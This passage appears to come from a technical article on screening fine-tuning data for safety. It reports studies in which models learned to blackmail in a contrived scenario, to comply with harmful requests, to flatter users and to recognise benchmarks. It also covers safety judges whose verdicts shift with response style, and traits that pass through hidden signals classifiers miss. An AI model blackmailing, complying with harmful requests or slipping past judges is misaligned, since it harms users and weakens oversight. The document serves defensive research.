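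| TOSS | Harmful data, good task data and two reference models | 1.72 times | About 90% of tokens, including parts of risky responses |
| Weighted segments | A guard model and the original model | A guard pass for every segment | Safe segments, and the original model's behaviour elsewhere |

The figures for DualSelect and TOSS come from the same test by Chen and colleagues, in which SEAL took 2.05 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Developers can reuse some of this computation. TOSS's masks also improved two smaller Llama models with the same tokeniser, and the guard's scores don't depend on the model in training, so a developer can store them.

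TOSS and the guard model score parts of a response, but their scores stay fixed while the model trains. High-gradient filtering and DualSelect update their scores during training but score only whole examples. Chen and colleagues list finer-grained token selection as future work.

The safety scores are not comparable enough to rank the five methods. The teams used different base models, from one to eight billion parameters, and measured safety by attack success, refusal rates, or wins against another model. Results differ even for the same method. For TOSS on Llama-3-8B and RedOrca, Li and colleagues report an average safety win rate of 88.2%, while Chen and colleagues report 82.1%. Whether TOSS scores above DualSelect, at 88.0%, depends on which figure is used.

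## When removing risky examples does not remove the behaviour

A gate can miss risky examples. Even when it removes them, the behaviour can remain because the rest of the data or the model's earlier training supports it.

### What a gate leaves in the pool

If 1% of a pool of 100,000 examples is risky, a filter that catches 90% of the risky examples and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will remove 900 risky examples and 4,950 harmless ones. It will leave 100 risky examples among the remaining 94,150. About 85% of the removed examples are harmless. If many of those are innocent prompts that sound dangerous, the filter has also removed the data that keeps a model from over-refusing.

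It is hard to say how much damage the other 100 examples would do. He et al. made a safe Llama model answer most harmful requests by training it on 100 chosen Alpaca examples. But those were the whole training set, whereas the 100 examples here would be about 0.1% of the data, and the rest would also shape the updates. Training on all of Alpaca, which includes the same 100 examples He et al. chose, did only about half as much damage.

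The share of bad data matters as well as the count. One experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied only the proportion of incorrect ones. Misaligned answers began to appear at some proportion between 25% and 75%. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, note that groups of examples making up about 0.1% of a preference dataset often don't change the model noticeably.

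That is only mildly reassuring, because the 100 remaining risky examples are the ones the gate misclassified as harmless, not a random sample. Later selection can also concentrate them. If a developer keeps the hardest tenth of the remaining pool and all 100 fall in it, their share rises from 0.1% to 1.1%.

### Judges that react to style

The example assumes that the gate always misses 10% of risky examples, but if the gate uses an automatic judge, its miss rate can depend on how a response is written. *Reliable to Expressive* (Lim, Choi and Kim, 2026) cites a finding from *Know Thy Judge* (2025) that small style changes shifted a judge's miss rate for harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. If the miss rate in the example rose from 10% to 34%, the gate would leave 340 risky examples instead of 100.

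*Style Over Substance* (2026) reports a more controlled test, in which eight judges were given the same content in different styles. Some verdicts flipped, and a check against human labels confirmed that the flips were errors. The study also compared the flips with each judge's noise, since a judge may change its verdict on identical input.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. Lim and colleagues had judges grade the same 520 responses on financial topics using three versions of the criteria. The table shows each judge's accuracy against human labels.

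| Judge | Harmful-behaviour criteria | Policy criteria | Finance criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 75.0% | 59.6% | 84.2% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 65.2% | 87.3% | 63.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 91.0% | 92.2% | 92.3% |
| Lim and colleagues' 12B judge | 94.2% | 94.1% | 94.9% |

Researchers trained their own judge on a curriculum that started with one fixed set of criteria and gradually added varied ones. Mixing in the varied criteria from the start made the judge less consistent than leaving them out. So judges can become more consistent, although this test covered only one subject area and varied the criteria but not the style of the responses.

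A style bias would also make a gate's mistakes cluster. If the judge tends to rate the style of one data source as safe, most of the risky examples that the gate misses may come from that source. A second gate built on a similar judge would probably miss many of the same examples.

### Google DeepMind's study of failed filters

Even an accurate gate may not remove a behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had found, in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from pretraining and SFT together rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. An obvious remedy was to delete the SFT responses that showed an unwanted trait, but this often worked surprisingly poorly. In June 2026 the team published an informal study of the reasons, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* It covers three traits:

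- Negative emotion is how much distress the model expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, on a scale from 0 to 10.
- Date confusion is how often the model doubts that the year is really 2026, across 800 requests to summarise documents from that year.
- Blackmail is how often the model resorts to it in a contrived scenario that offers the opportunity.

Gemini 3 Flash showed all three after SFT, and Olmo 3 did not. The team therefore trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and varied which models generated the responses. One set used Olmo's original responses, generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each generated another set.

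Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but not when the model trained on Olmo's original ones. The prompts were identical, so the responses caused the difference. With the three datasets that each used a single teacher (the model that wrote the responses), the trained model's scores also tended to follow the teacher's. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher hardly affected it.

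The team had started with seven possible reasons why filtering fails. The verdicts below apply to date confusion and blackmail.

| Possible reason | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild versions of the trait, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
| The trait passes through unrelated data (subliminal learning) | Unlikely |
| SFT tells the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts what it learned about Gemini in pretraining | Unlikely in its simplest form, since the three traits behave differently |
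| The remaining responses suggest an assistant with the trait, and the model adopts that character | Still possible, with mild support |
| The prompts don't settle how to behave, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely, since the same prompts gave different results |
| Certain prompts cause the trait, even with good responses | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Unlikely, since Olmo's data removed it |

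Next, the team looked for the prompts that mattered most. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts on which a response mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the 540 on which a response involved role-play. The team then either replaced the responses to those prompts or dropped the prompts altogether:

| Responses to the key prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Does the trait appear? |
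|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Yes |
| Olmo's original data | Gemini's | No |
| None: prompts dropped | Gemini's | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Gemini's | Olmo's original data | Yes |

Using a different teacher for 5% to 7% of the prompts removed the trait, but deleting those same prompts had almost no effect. For date confusion, the amount of changed data can't explain the removal, because replacing responses at random reduced the trait only in proportion to the number replaced.

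A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the other 93% of Gemini's responses raise the model's logit for doubting the date, relative to accepting it, to 2, and the date prompts add another 0.5. The model then doubts the date 92% of the time. Removing the date prompts lowers the logit to 2 and the rate to 88%. If new responses to those prompts instead lower the logit by 4, from 2 to −2, the rate falls to 12%. Replacement has the larger effect because it removes the responses that encourage the behaviour and also adds ones that discourage it. The team points out that replacement is a larger intervention than filtering.

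Blackmail was easier to introduce than date confusion. Blackmail increased when Gemini's responses to 89 safety prompts, less than 1% of the mix, were added to Olmo's data. So a group of examples too small to affect one trait can still affect another.

The blackmail results are harder to interpret. They were noisier, and Olmo may avoid blackmail mainly because it rarely notices the opportunity. Training Gemini on Olmo's data also made it notice the opportunity slightly less often. But when it did notice, it was less likely to blackmail than after training on any of the other sets, so noticing less often does not explain the whole change.

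### Subliminal learning

One of the seven explanations is that a trait can pass from one model to another through data unrelated to it. In *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers picked up the trait. Broad misalignment was passed on in the same way. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, neither language-model classifiers nor people who read many of the examples could reliably detect the traits in the data.

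If subliminal learning happened in ordinary SFT, no content filter could prevent it. But it did not occur when the teacher and student had different base models, which suggests that the signal is a pattern specific to one model. Google DeepMind's student (Gemini 3 Flash) and teacher (Gemini 3.1 Pro) started from different parameters, which is the team's main reason for doubting that subliminal learning explains their results.

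Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is even more fragile. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal. The strength of the effect depended on the rank of the low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which sets the size of the small matrices it trains. When the animal was the wolf, the share of answers naming it was 8.9% before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters.

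The result also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. When the researchers left out Qwen's default system prompt at test time, the figure fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

The title of their paper slightly overstates the evidence. The original team also found subliminal learning in GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method. Most experiments on safety data use low-rank adaptation, so an artefact of that method could still affect them. But when a behaviour survives the deletion of SFT examples, it seems more likely that the filtering missed a mild version of the trait or that the remaining responses share a consistent character.

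### Tracing harmful compliance to preference pairs

Deletion has worked better on preference data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri (2026), examines a fault in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. After SFT, the model refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. After DPO, it often complied. (Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models.)

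To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts on which the two versions of the model behaved differently. For each, they subtracted the internal representation of the SFT version's refusal from that of the DPO version's compliant answer, then averaged the results into a direction $v$. Each preference pair got the score

$$s_i = \cos\!\big(h(x_i, y_w) - h(x_i, y_l),\; v\big)$$

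where $h$ is the representation of a response in the SFT model. A high score means that the chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the faulty model differs from the safe one. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused.

They then changed the dataset of 378,000 pairs and repeated the DPO training:

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses |
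|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the worst four of 20 source models | 84% |

Removing the pairs didn't worsen mathematics, instruction following or over-refusal, but swapping the labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. The method needs a model that already shows the unwanted behaviour, so it can help fix the next training run but can't screen data for the first.

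In September 2026, Ai2 described how Goodfire had used the preference data behind Olmo 3 to predict such faults before a full training run. Bhalla and colleagues report this research in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, some of which people can interpret. They compared the features of the chosen and rejected responses, grouped the features, and predicted which groups would become more or less common after DPO.

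The predictions matched the actual changes closely across the whole dataset ($R^2 = 0.9$), but less closely for behaviours tied to one kind of prompt ($R^2 = 0.58$). Both tests used prompts from the training dataset, so predictions could be less accurate for unfamiliar prompts.

One prediction was that the model would become less safe, and it did. Many of the responsible pairs rewarded going along with a harmful request framed as fiction. Bhalla and colleagues tried several remedies, including filtering and reward shaping, which changes the reward $r$ instead of the data:

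$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y)$$

Here $s_u$ measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted behaviour $u$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Filtering can at best stop the model from learning $u$ from the data, whereas a large enough $\lambda$ can train the model away from $u$. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the most consistent way to increase refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It kept most of the general improvement from DPO.

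Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the same tools did less well on narrower behaviours. Goodfire tried to stop DPO from teaching the model to flatter users who had odd physics theories, write a questionable kind of fan fiction, recognise benchmark questions and invent links to sensitive resources. The best remedy reduced all four behaviours on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links, and even these didn't return to their earlier level. Goodfire deserves credit for reporting these failures, since it is building the method into a commercial product.

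### Do the findings conflict?

Deleting data cut harmful compliance by 63% in one experiment but barely changed date confusion in another. The difference may come from how each model behaved before the training. OLMo 2 already refused the harmful requests before DPO, and particular preference pairs then taught it to comply. Without those pairs, it mostly keeps refusing. Pretrained Gemini had no earlier assistant behaviour to keep, so even without the 734 date prompts, it had to learn how an assistant behaves from 9,266 other responses by the same teacher.

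The traits also differ in how easy they are to find in the training data. Compliance is easy to find in a preference pair where one response complies and the other refuses, but a tendency to doubt the date may be consistent with thousands of responses that never mention a date.

The fan fiction results support this explanation, because Bhalla and colleagues ran into much the same problem as Google DeepMind. They filtered the relevant pairs out of the DPO data, but training still strengthened the behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the earlier SFT data, and filtering the DPO data could not remove what the model had already learned from those.

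The two lines of work otherwise agree that reversing or replacing the lesson had more effect than deleting it, and that results depended heavily on which model had written the responses. The fallback explanation is plausible but unproven. A direct test would be to remove the same trait from SFT data and from preference data.

### Testing the model and replacing responses

Training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. A developer who screens data should therefore also test the trained model, and compare it with a model trained on the original data with the same number of examples removed at random.

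The tests need to cover more than plain harmful requests. OLMo 2 refused those before and after DPO, and the problem appeared only when a request included a formatting instruction. Tests that find no harmful answers can also miss rare failures. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of giving none on 300 random prompts.

Internal measurements may give an earlier warning than misalignment tests. In the experiment with 6,000 examples, a feature linked to misalignment became active when 5% of the data was incorrect, while the tests still detected no misalignment. Predictions from the training data can also suggest behaviours to test that nobody would otherwise have thought of, like the fan fiction.

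When a gate flags an example, the developer can replace the response instead of deleting the example. For pair E in the invented pool, the developer could replace the dangerous instructions with a refusal that offers safe chemistry advice. Training on the new pair teaches the model how to respond to that prompt. If the pair were deleted, the model would have to generalise from other examples.

Replacing responses also carries risks. A new teacher model may introduce its own unwanted traits. If the gate in the opening example replaced every flagged response with a standard refusal, the training set would gain 900 refusals of harmful requests and 4,950 refusals of harmless ones, assuming that each risky example came from a harmful prompt. Having a well-tested model write a new response to each flagged prompt would be better, because harmless requests would still get helpful answers.
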